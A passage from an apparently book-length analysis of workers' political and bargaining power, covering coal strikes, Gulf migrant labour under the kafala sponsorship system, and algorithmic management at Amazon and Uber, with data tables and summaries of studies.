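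Citizenship also affected what strikes could achieve. Car makers in north-western Europe relied heavily on foreign workers, while those in Italy and Spain hired migrants from poorer regions of their own countries. Silver finds that the Italian and Spanish strikes were more explosive and became part of wider movements for political change. Employers in Italy and Spain also had fewer sources of replacement workers, so citizenship was not the only difference.

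Employers could not easily move a port or railway, so they changed the technology. Loading a ship took far fewer dockers once cargo was packed in shipping containers. Shipping and dock workers accounted for 52 per cent of reports of transport unrest over the whole period but only 7 per cent in the 1990s. New machines also weakened car workers. After the Italian strikes of 1969, Fiat gave workers' delegates a say in how it organised production, but around 1980 it automated without their agreement and cut its workforce from 140,000 to 90,000.

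### Did strikes bring the vote?

Mitchell thinks the threat of strikes helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting universal suffrage and welfare. The order of events in Britain does not fit this very well, because the largest coal strikes came after Parliament extended the vote in 1867 and 1884. Both extensions owed much to competition between parties. France gave all men the vote in 1848, before coal strikes could threaten the whole country.

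War is another explanation. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, partly because it was hard to deny it to returning soldiers. Reports of unrest in Silver's data rose from 196 in 1915 to 2,720 in 1919, so most of the strike wave came after this reform. Politicians may still have feared such a wave, especially after the Russian Revolution of 1917. Because war, revolution and strikes came close together, nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

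Coal's role can also be overstated. Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, questions what happens to politics when a fuel's physical properties become a source of political agency. Mitchell denies that fuels determine political outcomes and stresses the alliances people built around them. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that miners in most countries did not win the vote by stopping the coal supply, but that their position in the economy gave their unions the strength and money to make use of the vote.

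### When other fuels replaced coal

Oil weakened miners' position. Producing it takes fewer workers than mining coal for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines replace many railway workers, and companies can redirect tankers when a strike closes one source. For example, if a country lands 25 loads of oil a day at each of four ports, and each port can handle 35, a dock strike at one port leaves the other three able to land 105 loads, enough to replace the lost supply. A strike at a single railway junction that carried all 100 loads would stop the whole supply.

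According to Mitchell, American planners after the Second World War encouraged Europe to switch to oil partly to undermine its coal miners. Europe would probably have switched anyway, since oil was cheap and easy to use. The switch was slow enough that British miners won two more large disputes. Coal still produced most of Britain's electricity in 1972, when about 280,000 miners struck for seven weeks, blocked fuel depots and won a large pay rise. They struck again in February 1974, soon after the price of oil roughly quadrupled. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election on who governed Britain and lost office. By the strike of 1984–85, the government had built up large coal stocks and could burn more oil in power stations, and the miners lost after staying out for a year.

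### Miners and the earlier groups compared

The table scores each group from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong) on the five conditions. A high score always favours the workers, so a 2 for coercion means they faced little of it. Political standing includes arms as well as votes. The scores are rough judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended. Adding them up would mislead, because a high score on one condition cannot always make up for a 0 on another.

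Being hard to replace was not enough to win workers political power, and it was not always necessary. Serfs in Estonia and Bohemia gained no political say even though they were hard to replace. California's grape pickers, who were easy to replace, won a law with the help of shoppers and politicians. The three groups that scored 0 for acting together made no political gains where they worked. Only British miners and freed people in Jamaica had no 0 in any column. The miners kept their political gains, but the Jamaicans lost theirs when the assembly abolished itself.

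| Group | Hard to replace | Outside option | Acting together | Little coercion | Political standing | Political gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal miners, 1890–1914 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Labour laws and seats in Parliament |
| English villeins after 1350 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None nationally |
| Estonian and Bohemian serfs, 1650–1757 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Russian former serfs, 1861–64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A minority of seats in most local assemblies |
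| Enslaved people in the Americas in peacetime | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Enslaved people in the US, 1861–65 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Freedom, then votes for men that most later lost |
| Freed people in Jamaica, 1838–65 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Some votes, until the assembly abolished itself |
| Black farm workers in the US South, 1900–40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None, except for those who left |
| English farm labourers, 1830–34 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
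| English farm labourers, 1872–84 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The vote, with Liberal support |
| Braceros, 1942–64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| California grape pickers, 1965–75 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A state law on union elections |

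## Migrant workers in the Gulf states, 1950 to 2026

As Europe switched from coal to oil, much of its new fuel came from the Persian Gulf. Oil workers there also went on strike, and won some concessions on pay but no political rights. Foreigners now do most of the work in the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), from building towers to looking after children, and almost none of them can vote or become citizens.

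| State | Foreigners' share of residents | Foreigners' share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | nearly 90% | about 95% |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | nearly 90% | over 90% |
| Kuwait | about 70% | about 85% |
| Bahrain | just over 50% | nearly 80% |
| Oman | just over 40% | 75 to 80% |
| Saudi Arabia | just over 40% | about 75% |

These are approximate shares for the early 2020s, and they include engineers and doctors as well as labourers. Private firms depend on foreigners even more. In Qatar, foreigners made up 99.8 per cent of the private-sector workforce (Thiollet 2016, *Managing migrant labour in the Gulf*).

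### The oil strikes of the 1950s

The Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), which produced Saudi Arabia's oil, separated its workers by nationality. Americans lived in bungalows near shops and cinemas, while Saudis lived in bunkhouses or shanties. In *America's Kingdom*, Vitalis compares the camps to the segregated American South.

Unequal treatment soon caused strikes. Matthiesen (2014), in *Migration, Minorities, and Radical Networks*, reports that 137 Arab drillers at Aramco stopped work in July 1945 because Americans and other foreigners had better pay and benefits. Some 1,700 Italian workers joined them, and by August all 9,000 of the company's Arab workers were on strike. Aramco had to negotiate with a workers' committee, though the local governor had chosen its members.

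Aramco then hired fewer Italians and more Arabs, partly because of the strikes and partly to save money, according to Thiollet. This did not reduce political agitation in the workforce, because some of the Palestinians, Syrians and Lebanese who came were nationalists or communists. Teachers in the company's schools passed banned magazines to students and oil workers.

In 1953 seven Saudis who had studied abroad asked Aramco and the government to recognise them as the workers' representatives. The government arrested them on 15 October, and Aramco's workers went on strike for about two weeks. In the town of Qatif, strikers met in Shia mourning halls, which the company did not control. The government and Aramco deported many of the foreigners involved. After the king died in November, Aramco had to make some concessions. Wikipedia's *1953 Aramco Saudi Arabia strike* lists promises of a small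 wage increase, better transport and an improved way to report grievances.

By 1956 the movement had become more openly political. When the new king visited the oil fields, demonstrators demanded the nationalisation of Aramco and the removal of an American military base. In June workers began a general strike for better pay and the right to form unions. The government crushed it, jailed the leaders and banned all strikes.

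Events in nearby Bahrain, then under British protection, went much the same way. Sunni and Shia leaders formed a committee in 1954 that organised strikes and demanded an elected parliament and legal trade unions. Protests against the British and French attack on Egypt turned violent in late 1956. Police arrested the committee's leaders, and Britain shipped three of them to a prison on St Helena, in the South Atlantic.

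### From Arab to Asian workers

Gulf employers later replaced many Arab migrants with workers from South and South-East Asia. According to LPE Project's *American Kafala*, governments did this partly to suppress Arab political and labour activism. The Asian workers shared neither a language nor a political movement with most citizens. Companies also separated workers by nationality. *Andrea Wright, Unruly Labor*, an interview with the anthropologist about her history of oil workers, identifies this separation as one influence on how workers protested.

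However, the timing suggests that the strikes were only part of the reason for this shift, which took place mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, up to 30 years after the strike of 1956. Rising oil revenue had by then created far more jobs, and the number of migrants in the Middle East grew from 800,000 in 1970 to 1.8 million in 1975. Asian workers were also cheaper. Thiollet concludes that both politics and cost mattered.

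Chalcraft (2010), in *Monarchy, migration and hegemony in the Arabian Peninsula*, argues that migration did not always divide workers and protect kings. In the 1950s and 1960s, Palestinian, Egyptian and Yemeni migrants joined Saudi and Kuwaiti opponents of monarchy. From the 1970s, migration helped these monarchies. Money that migrants sent home made poorer Arab governments less willing to oppose Gulf rulers, and Arab nationalism declined. Migrants lost their local allies and could protest only about matters such as wages.

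Saudi Arabia deported foreign strikers in 1953 but faced another general strike in 1956, because Saudi workers, who could not be deported, rebuilt the movement. Deportation became much more effective once few citizens worked alongside the migrants.

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait forced out large numbers of foreign workers in 1990 and 1991. Yemenis were the largest foreign community in Saudi Arabia and made up 27 per cent of the workforce, by Thiollet's figures. They had been exempt from the usual sponsorship rules. When Yemen's president seemed to side with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, the Saudi government removed the exemption, and about a million Yemenis had to leave. Kuwait drove out most of its Palestinians after the war. Both economies needed such workers, but they could recruit replacements from elsewhere.

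### How sponsorship holds workers in place

Kafala is the sponsorship system that makes a migrant's right to live and work in a Gulf state depend on an employer. According to Wikipedia's *Kafala system*, some scholars trace it to a Bedouin custom of protecting visitors. Boodrookas (2021) objects in *Reconceptualizing Noncitizen Labor Rights in the Persian Gulf* that no government could impose such a system before it had borders and passports.

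He traces the sponsorship system to British rule. In the late 1920s officials let pearl-boat captains bring crews to Bahrain if the captains took responsibility for sending them home after the season. In the 1940s a British official there ordered workers to get their employer's permission before changing jobs, and the Bahrain Petroleum Company lobbied for easier deportation to stop workers organising. Kuwait adopted a form of sponsorship in 1949, Saudi Arabia in 1952 and Qatar in 1955. The parts of the system that weaken workers seem to be modern, although custom may have made the rules easier to accept.

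The rules differ between states and have changed over time, but a labourer under the traditional system goes through roughly these steps.

| Step | Effect on the worker | Condition affected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment debt | Going home early means returning with a loan and no job to repay it | Outside option |
| Finding a sponsor | The employer recruits from a huge pool abroad and can do so again | Replaceability |
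| Temporary permit | Years of work bring no vote and rarely citizenship | Political standing |
| Permission to change job or leave | The employer can block a better offer or a trip home | Outside option |
| Absconding charge | A worker who leaves without permission risks arrest | Exposure to coercion |
| Deportation | Police can remove strike leaders and scatter their followers | Ability to act together |

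Suppose a man borrows $2,400 to pay a recruitment agent and earns $300 a month, about the average in the UAE around 2010. If he can put $200 a month towards the loan, repaying it takes a year, even without interest. If he loses the job after six months, he goes home owing $1,200. He knows this even if his employer never threatens him. The UAE forbids employers to pass recruitment fees on to workers, but agents in the workers' own countries often charge them anyway.

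The state also helps employers coerce workers. In the UAE, the fee employers pay for each migrant's labour card covers the cost of catching and deporting workers who abscond. Sharing this cost among all employers makes it cheaper for each of them to keep an unwilling worker. Many employers also keep workers' passports, although this is generally illegal.

Domestic workers are usually in a weaker position than builders. They live in the employer's home, often alone, and most labour laws have excluded them or given them fewer rights. Boodrookas stresses that sponsorship is only one of several restraints. If a state abolished sponsorship but kept its nationality laws and its power to deport people who lose their jobs, most migrants would still find it risky to complain.

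### Letting workers change jobs in the UAE

The UAE relaxed one of these rules in January 2011. Until then, a migrant whose three-year contract had ended needed a "no-objection certificate" from the old employer to work for a new one. Without it, he had to renew the contract or go home for at least six months. The reform let him change employers without the certificate, but only after his contract had expired.

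Naidu, Nyarko and Wang measured the effect in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market* (2014). They used a payroll company's monthly records for 427,265 workers at 20,366 firms from January 2009 to October 2012, and matched most of these with contract dates from the Ministry of Labour.

A worker whose contract ended in December 2010 missed the reform, while one whose contract ended in January 2011 could change employers freely. Both had signed about three years earlier, before officials were seriously discussing reform, so they could not have timed their contracts to benefit. Naidu and colleagues compared each worker's earnings in the three months before and after expiry, then checked whether the change was larger for contracts that expired after the reform.

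Earnings rose by about 11 per cent more when a contract expired after the reform than before it. Workers became about four percentage points less likely to leave the country in each of the three months after expiry. They were also roughly twice as likely to change employers, but this meant only two more moves for every hundred expiring contracts. Most of those who gained stayed with the same firm, so being able to change employers evidently improved workers' pay even when they did not move.

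Naidu and colleagues use monopsony power, an employer's ability to hold wages down without losing all its workers, to explain why firms both paid more and kept more of their workers. Suppose a firm keeps 100 workers at $300 a month and would have to pay $330 to keep 110. Because everyone gets the higher wage, the monthly bill would rise from $30,000 to $36,300. Each of the ten extra workers would therefore cost $630, so the firm lets them go if they produce only $550 each.

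When other firms can hire the workers, a small difference in pay has more effect on whether they stay. If $320 each is now enough to keep 110 workers, the wage bill is $35,200 and each of the extra ten costs $520. The firm gains by raising pay and keeping all ten. Naidu and colleagues estimate that workers received about half the value of what they produced before the reform, and up to 60 per cent afterwards. These shares are less certain than the rise in earnings because they rely on further assumptions, including how easily new recruits can replace existing workers.

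The size of that rise is uncertain too. The estimate falls to about 5 per cent when Naidu and colleagues allow for each worker's earlier earnings. Under extreme assumptions about the people who left the country, it ranges from 3 to 18 per cent. The government shortened new contracts from three years to two at the same time as the reform, though Naidu and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the increase. The data exclude domestic workers, who came under a different ministry.

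The reform may have hurt people who had not yet migrated. Firms with more contracts expiring after the reform hired about 2 per cent fewer new recruits, for a typical difference between firms, and paid them about 3 per cent less. This evidence is weaker, and the fall in pay is no longer clear in some smaller samples. But it points to a trade-off, because employers have less reason to pay to bring in migrants who can leave after one contract. Some people in Bangladesh or Nepal may therefore never get a job that they would have accepted on worse terms.

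The cabinet introduced this reform after a similar change in Bahrain in 2009. The labour minister said it would make the labour market more efficient, but one employer complained, "We used to have control over them." The migrants did not vote for the reform or negotiate it.

### Strikes since 2005

Migrants in the Gulf have rarely had a usable right to strike, and they have seldom gone on strike. Paul (1986), in *Owen, Migrant Workers in the Gulf*, mentions a stoppage by Pakistani bus drivers in Kuwait and an uprising by Korean construction workers in Saudi Arabia as exceptions. A building boom after 2000 brought more strikes, and Boodrookas reports that some involved tens of thousands of people. Employers housed workers in large camps, often shared by several firms, so men with the same complaint could meet every evening.

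Unpaid wages were a common cause of protests. In September 2005 hundreds of labourers blocked a main road in Dubai because their employer had not paid them for months. The labour ministry ordered the company to pay. In March 2006 about 2,500 workers at the Burj Dubai, now the Burj Khalifa, rioted over pay and treatment and caused about $1 million in damage. Officials said they would allow unions, but never did. When thousands protested in Dubai in October 2007, police detained about 4,000 of them, and the authorities decided to deport about 160.

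In July 2008, after several thousand Bangladeshi cleaners went on strike, Kuwait's government set a minimum wage of 40 dinars a month, then about $150, for cleaners working on state contracts. Some had earned less than half of that. The government also deported about 1,000 Bangladeshis, so many of the strikers did not receive the new wage. Some of those deported said they had taken no part in the strike.

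Foreign publicity did not always protect strikers either. In October 2013, workers employed by a contractor on New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi struck for higher pay, and the authorities deported a few hundred people. In August 2022, three months before the football World Cup in Qatar, at least 60 workers demonstrated in Doha over unpaid wages. The Qatari government said it would pay what they were owed, but it deported some of them.

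These governments could meet a demand about wages without giving migrants the right to make further demands. Paying the wages ended the dispute, and deportation discouraged new ones. Some strikes may have led to wider rules. In 2009, after several years of protests over unpaid wages, the UAE began requiring firms to pay workers through a system that recorded each payment. The system could detect non-payment, but workers still had no union to act on it.

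### Reforms in Qatar and Saudi Arabia

Qatar came under unusual pressure after FIFA, football's governing body, chose it in December 2010 to host the 2022 World Cup. In September 2013 the Guardian published an investigation into the treatment of construction workers there. Jacobin's *Gravediggers of the Gulf* (2015) recounts how the investigation added accusations of slave labour to existing ones of vote-buying.

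Migrants' home governments put limited pressure on Qatar. Nepal recalled its ambassador in 2013 after she described Qatar as an "open jail". Nepal depended heavily on the money its workers sent home, and Qatar could recruit people from many other countries. The Philippines had more success with Kuwait. In 2018 it stopped sending new workers after the murder of a Filipina maid, and Kuwait agreed that Filipino workers could keep their passports and phones. The Philippines supplied a large share of Kuwait's domestic workers, and families could not replace them quickly.

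Unions abroad put pressure on Qatar through the ILO, the UN labour agency. In June 2014 workers' delegates at the ILO filed a complaint against Qatar that could have led to a formal commission of inquiry. The ILO closed the case in November 2017, after Qatar agreed to a three-year reform programme. Qatar also had a strong reason to look for support elsewhere, because Saudi Arabia and several allies had cut relations with it in June 2017.

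Qatar stopped requiring exit permits for most private-sector workers in 2018 and for most other migrants, including domestic workers, in 2020. It also let migrants change jobs without their employer's consent. In March 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus allowances for workers whose employers did not provide food and housing. Saudi Arabia eased its rules the same month, but left out domestic workers and some others.

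Saudi Arabia also had a domestic motive. Migrants cost less to employ than Saudis, which discourages private firms from hiring Saudis, and Boodrookas notes that the government wanted to narrow this cost gap. *Reforming labour market and migration regulation in Gulf states* (Hertog, 2022) identifies restrictions on migrants' mobility as a key reason for the gap. International attention increased when FIFA awarded Saudi Arabia the 2034 World Cup in December 2024.

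The table gives the main rules for private-sector workers at the end of 2025. Domestic workers often faced different ones.

| State | Changing employer without the old one's consent | Employer's consent to leave the country |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Allowed with notice since 2020 | Not needed by most workers since 2018 |
| Saudi Arabia | Usually allowed after one year, with notice, since 2021 | Not needed since 2021 |
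| UAE | Allowed at the end of a contract since 2011 | Not needed |
| Kuwait | Generally allowed after three years | Needed again since July 2025 |
| Bahrain | Generally allowed after one year since 2011 | Not needed |
| Oman | Allowed at the end of a contract since 2021 | Not needed |

Enforcement has been uneven. Many workers were able to use the new right, and Qatar approved more than 300,000 job changes in about two years. But some employers still demanded a letter of consent, cancelled a worker's permit or filed a false absconding charge when he tried to leave. A worker in debt may not be able to wait several weeks while officials investigate the charge.

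Boodrookas wrote in July 2021 that successive reforms had changed little in practice. This was a reasonable warning, but an early judgement on laws only months old. The UAE study suggests that he was too pessimistic about small legal changes, since one limited right to move seems to have raised pay substantially. His pessimism is more justified about whether such gains will last. Bahrain introduced a permit in 2017 that let some migrants work without a sponsor, then ended it in 2022 after businesses complained. Kuwait brought back exit permits in 2025, and the workers affected could not vote against either decision.

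### Citizens whose labour the state hardly needs

Gulf citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care, subsidised services, education grants and, in some cases, land. Many also have government jobs, which often have better pay and shorter hours than private ones. al-bab's *Gulf's employment crisis* (2014) describes providing these jobs as one of the chief ways rulers established their hold over society. A Gulf state would lose much less output if its citizens stopped work than if its migrants did, but citizens have a far stronger claim on its money.

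The usual explanation is the theory of the rentier state, which the economist Hossein Mahdavy set out in 1970 and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani later applied to the Arab world. A rentier state gets most of its income from abroad, typically by selling oil, and needs relatively few people to produce that income. It can give its citizens money instead of taxing them, so its rulers do not have to bargain with taxpayers, who in other countries have often demanded a say in government in return for paying. Some writers on AI see this as a warning about governments that no longer need their people's work.

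The theory also helps to explain why the Gulf states naturalise so few migrants. Suppose a country has 3 million residents, 300,000 of them citizens, and distributes $15 billion a year equally among the citizens. Each gets $50,000. If every resident became a citizen, each share would fall to $5,000. Existing citizens would lose even if the migrants' work had helped to produce much of the country's other income.

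The anthropologist Anh Longva, whom al-bab quotes, thought migrants mattered even more than oil to this arrangement in Kuwait. In her view, the presence of foreigners without rights helped a largely autocratic system survive. Citizens could avoid hard and low-status work, and had a privileged position to protect.

Boodrookas argues that among citizens, large merchants, landlords and builders benefit most from low-paid migrants, while young people struggle to compete with migrants for private-sector jobs. In the 1960s and 1970s, Kuwaiti trade unions wanted foreigners to have the same labour protections as citizens and equal union membership. A labour shortage during the oil boom of the mid-1970s strengthened their case, but the government suppressed the campaign and expanded temporary migration. As in eastern Europe under serfdom, a labour shortage did not help workers much as long as employers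 and the state could agree on how to control them.

Oil does not determine how much political say citizens have, either. Kuwait had an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws, while its equally rich neighbours had much weaker assemblies. Michael Ross found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic across the world, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. The theory is better at explaining how Gulf rulers can pay to avoid democracy than whether they will succeed.

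Rulers still need citizens for reasons other than production. Citizens fill senior posts in the government and security forces, belong to families whose support matters, and could help overthrow the monarchy. They are also much harder to expel than migrants. When protests spread across the Arab world in early 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. The foreign construction workers needed to build the housing received no comparable grant.

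Payments to citizens did not always prevent unrest, and they did not give citizens political control. Bahrain promised each family 1,000 dinars in February 2011, but large crowds still demanded democratic reform. The government crushed the protests with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces. It could not simply deport Bahraini protesters as it could migrant workers with expired permits, though it later stripped hundreds of people of their citizenship.

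Citizenship thus gives people a stronger claim on a Gulf state than the state's need for their labour does, but it protects them only while rulers respect it. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. His government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage.

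## Physical workers managed by software, 2010 to 2026

A warehouse worker in Alabama can change jobs without her employer's permission, which many migrants in the Gulf still cannot do, and she can vote if she is a citizen. But software may assign each item she picks, time her work and alert a manager if she is slow. Rogers (2020), in *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change*, defines algorithmic management as the use of data and algorithms to hire, direct, monitor, schedule or discipline workers. It differs from automation, in which a machine does the task itself. Workers managed this way are the closest existing case to AI-directed human labour, although human managers still set most of the rules and can overrule the software.

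### What the scanner records

Amazon's warehouses are among the best-studied examples. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on three online communities of Amazon workers between 2020 and 2022 and on interviews with 16 people from warehouses in 12 American states. A picker, who collects items from the shelves, logs in to a scanner with a badge at the start of a shift. Almost every item, shelf and container has a barcode, so each scan records who did what and when. The software turns the scans into an hourly "rate", which appears on a screen at the workstation and on managers' laptops. Workers who miss the required rate may be disciplined or dismissed.

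According to workers' online discussions, a new picker had to collect about 200 items an hour (one every 18 seconds), rising to 420 (one every 8.6 seconds) in the busiest weeks.

Workers who restock stations or clear away empty containers scan nothing, so somebody has to enter their work into the system by hand. Some new workers did not know how the company tracked them until a colleague explained it. Workers also had "tricks" for keeping their rate up, but Cheon and Erickson found that most of these suited managers, who wanted a high rate too. These tricks were therefore quite different from the slowdowns by which enslaved workers reduced their owners' output.

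A picker has almost none of the independence that coal miners had underground. The table lists the probable effect of each software function on workers' bargaining power, based on how the function works.

| Function | How it works | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | A scanner or app gives the next item or trip | New recruits need less knowledge, so workers are easier to replace |
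| Measuring pace | Software times each scan or trip | Managers can trace a slowdown to individuals |
| Setting pay | An app offers a separate price for each trip | Workers find it hard to compare pay and make a common demand |
| Dismissing people | Low rates or ratings lead to warnings or a blocked account | Employers can remove individuals quickly and cheaply |

Tight control of this kind may also harm workers' health. Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, surveyed 978 drivers and warehouse workers in Sweden. The 84 people under the most algorithmic management were about twice as likely as those under little or none to report severe distress, or an accident that kept them off work. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, income, union membership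 and other factors. But the study recruited people through Facebook and Instagram and surveyed them only once, so the software may not be the cause. Firms that use it heavily may also have harder or more dangerous jobs.

*The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* found a weaker link in a survey of 27,242 European workers in many occupations. Each additional management function that software performed was associated with 6 to 11 per cent higher odds of a health problem.

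In the Swedish survey, about 26 per cent of workers born outside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, were in the most heavily managed group, against 7 per cent of other workers. Nilsson and colleagues did not test this difference, but it fits the earlier cases in which people with poor alternatives faced the strictest supervision.

### Uber drivers' pay and unpaid waiting

Uber used to pay its British drivers a fixed share of each fare, most recently 75 per cent, and fares depended on distance and time. In early 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that Uber does not fully disclose.

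*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 258 Uber drivers, who had made about 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had obtained their data from Uber under data protection law, with help from the non-profit Worker Info Exchange.

| Average pay per hour, after inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
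| Counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only time on a trip or driving to a pickup | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Drivers paid for fuel, insurance and repairs out of these amounts. Pay for time on the job hardly fell, so most of the loss came from longer waits. The averages imply that drivers spent about 60 per cent of their logged-in time on paid work before the change and 53 per cent after it.

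Unpaid waiting gives a platform a reason to recruit more drivers than it needs. Suppose passengers want 100 half-hour trips in an hour, and each trip pays the driver £15. Drivers earn an average of £25 an hour if there are 60 of them and £15 if there are 100. The platform pays £1,500 either way, and passengers get a car sooner with more drivers. One driver told the researchers that "it doesn't cost Uber anything to have every one of us on the road". The landlord of the field with ten places also gained from spare workers, but those workers could earn something elsewhere while they waited.

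Dynamic pricing also changed how Uber and its drivers divided fares. Uber's average cut stayed at 25 per cent, as the company has said, but its median cut rose to 29 per cent because it took a larger share of expensive trips. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and drivers who seek help with their data may be unhappier than most. The claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker still. A model based on trips from 2022 failed completely to predict pay in 2023, but one based on trips from 2017 explained 79 per cent of the variation. If dynamic pricing had made past trips useless for predicting pay, the 2017 model should have failed too.

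Uber drivers had already won a case in the UK Supreme Court, which ruled in 2021 that they were workers and that their working time included waiting for a trip with the app on. The ruling improved their legal status, but according to Binns and colleagues, Uber still pays only for the drive to the pickup and the trip itself. This pay rule matters most when there are too many drivers.

### Union votes and contracts at Amazon

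Employers can also use software to make organising harder. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe three methods: keeping workers apart, gathering information about those who organise, and sending anti-union messages through workplace networks.

Amazon used all or most of these methods in the years around the 2021 union vote at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. *Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025) examines the campaign there using 42 interviews and court documents. According to Boguslaw's (2025) summary of the study, Amazon sent anti-union messages through work devices and the app that employees needed for shifts and pay records. Staff scanned workers at compulsory meetings to check their output and disciplinary records. Amazon also monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, for complaints and planned strikes.

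Amazon also made the work more bearable during the campaign by ending automatic dismissals for missed quotas and sending human resources staff to listen to complaints. Like the back pay that Gulf governments arranged for strikers, these concessions addressed grievances but gave workers no power to keep what they had gained. Amazon could tighten the rules again by changing its software.

Workers at Bessemer rejected the union by 1,798 votes to 738. A single vote is not enough to distinguish the effect of surveillance from those of local wages, ordinary persuasion or doubts about the union, though Boguslaw treats the result as proof that the surveillance works. The software probably makes organising harder, but Amazon workers on Staten Island, New York, voted for a union in 2022 despite the company's opposition.

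In November 2026, more than four years after winning their union election, the Staten Island workers still had no contract, according to AP's *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract*. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees unions, had ordered Amazon to negotiate, and the company was challenging the order. *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board was defending the order before a federal appeals court in October.

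Results elsewhere were also unsettled. In June 2026 a labour board judge ordered Amazon to bargain with the Teamsters union at a San Francisco delivery centre. Law360's *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility* notes that the case may let the board's Republican majority rethink the legal standard for such orders. In November the Teamsters said they had organised a group of drivers in Indiana, but Amazon disputed the claim (Kingston, 2026, *Teamsters say they’ve organized Amazon employees in Indiana; company demurs*).

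Amazon's first union contract in North America was in Canada and depended heavily on the state. In July 2025 the labour board of British Columbia recognised the union Unifor at a warehouse in Delta without a vote, because it found that Amazon's conduct had made a fair vote unlikely. Among other things, the company had hired people it did not need. Extra hiring can remove a union's majority. For example, 330 supporters are more than half of 600 workers but less than half of 700.

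Negotiations then failed. According to Unifor's *Labour board slams Amazon and orders first contract arbitration* (2026), the board ruled in August 2026 that an arbitrator would set the terms of a first contract. The resulting contract covers more than 700 workers and runs until November 2029. Amazon says the contract's terms are largely similar to what workers already had, and has asked a court to overturn the order that led to it.

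Many delivery drivers work for small contractors whose only customer is Amazon. When Amazon ends a contract, the contractor usually closes. The Teamsters (2026) say this has happened to 35 contractors in New York State since 2018, with the loss of more than 3,500 jobs. The union is in a dispute with Amazon and has reason to present the figures in the worst light. But the arrangement lets Amazon replace a contractor's whole workforce without dismissing anyone itself, which weakens drivers even if they all join a union.

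### The European Union's platform work directive

Rogers argues that labour law influences which technologies employers choose. American law generally lets employers collect data on workers and install new systems whatever the workers think, which makes it easier to use technology to control them. The European Union has moved in the other direction for people who find work through apps, who number about 43 million in the EU by the European Commission's estimate.

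The EU adopted its platform work directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls somebody's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. For existing contracts, this presumption applies only from the December 2026 deadline.

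The other part restricts algorithmic management. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), platforms may not let an algorithm dismiss people, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union. They must explain how their systems monitor and evaluate workers, and must consult workers' representatives before making major changes.

Most EU governments missed the directive's deadline. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully complied. A few others had laws that covered part of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Commission can take governments that missed the deadline to court, and the court may fine them.

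Even full compliance with the directive would not solve all of these workers' problems. A survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. Couriers who became employees could claim a minimum wage, and all couriers would be harder to dismiss or spy on. But the directive does not reduce the number of people willing to do the work, so a platform that had to pay more could hire fewer couriers and still fill every job.

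### When the employer cannot find anyone else

Scarcity should protect skilled tradespeople much better than parcel pickers. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $1 million a day but opens ten days late because the builder is 20 electricians short. The owner would gain by paying each of those electricians up to $500,000 extra to avoid the delay. The electricians would get far less than that if others could replace them, but rival builders would have good reason to bid for them. Software that recorded their pace would not change this, because a builder who dismissed a slow electrician would have no replacement.

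Such pay would not amount to political leverage, and it might not last, because more people would train as electricians and a finished building would need fewer of them. Electricians who moved between building sites would find it harder to win seats in a legislature than British miners did, though those who were citizens could still vote and contribute to a union.

### Errands for AI agents

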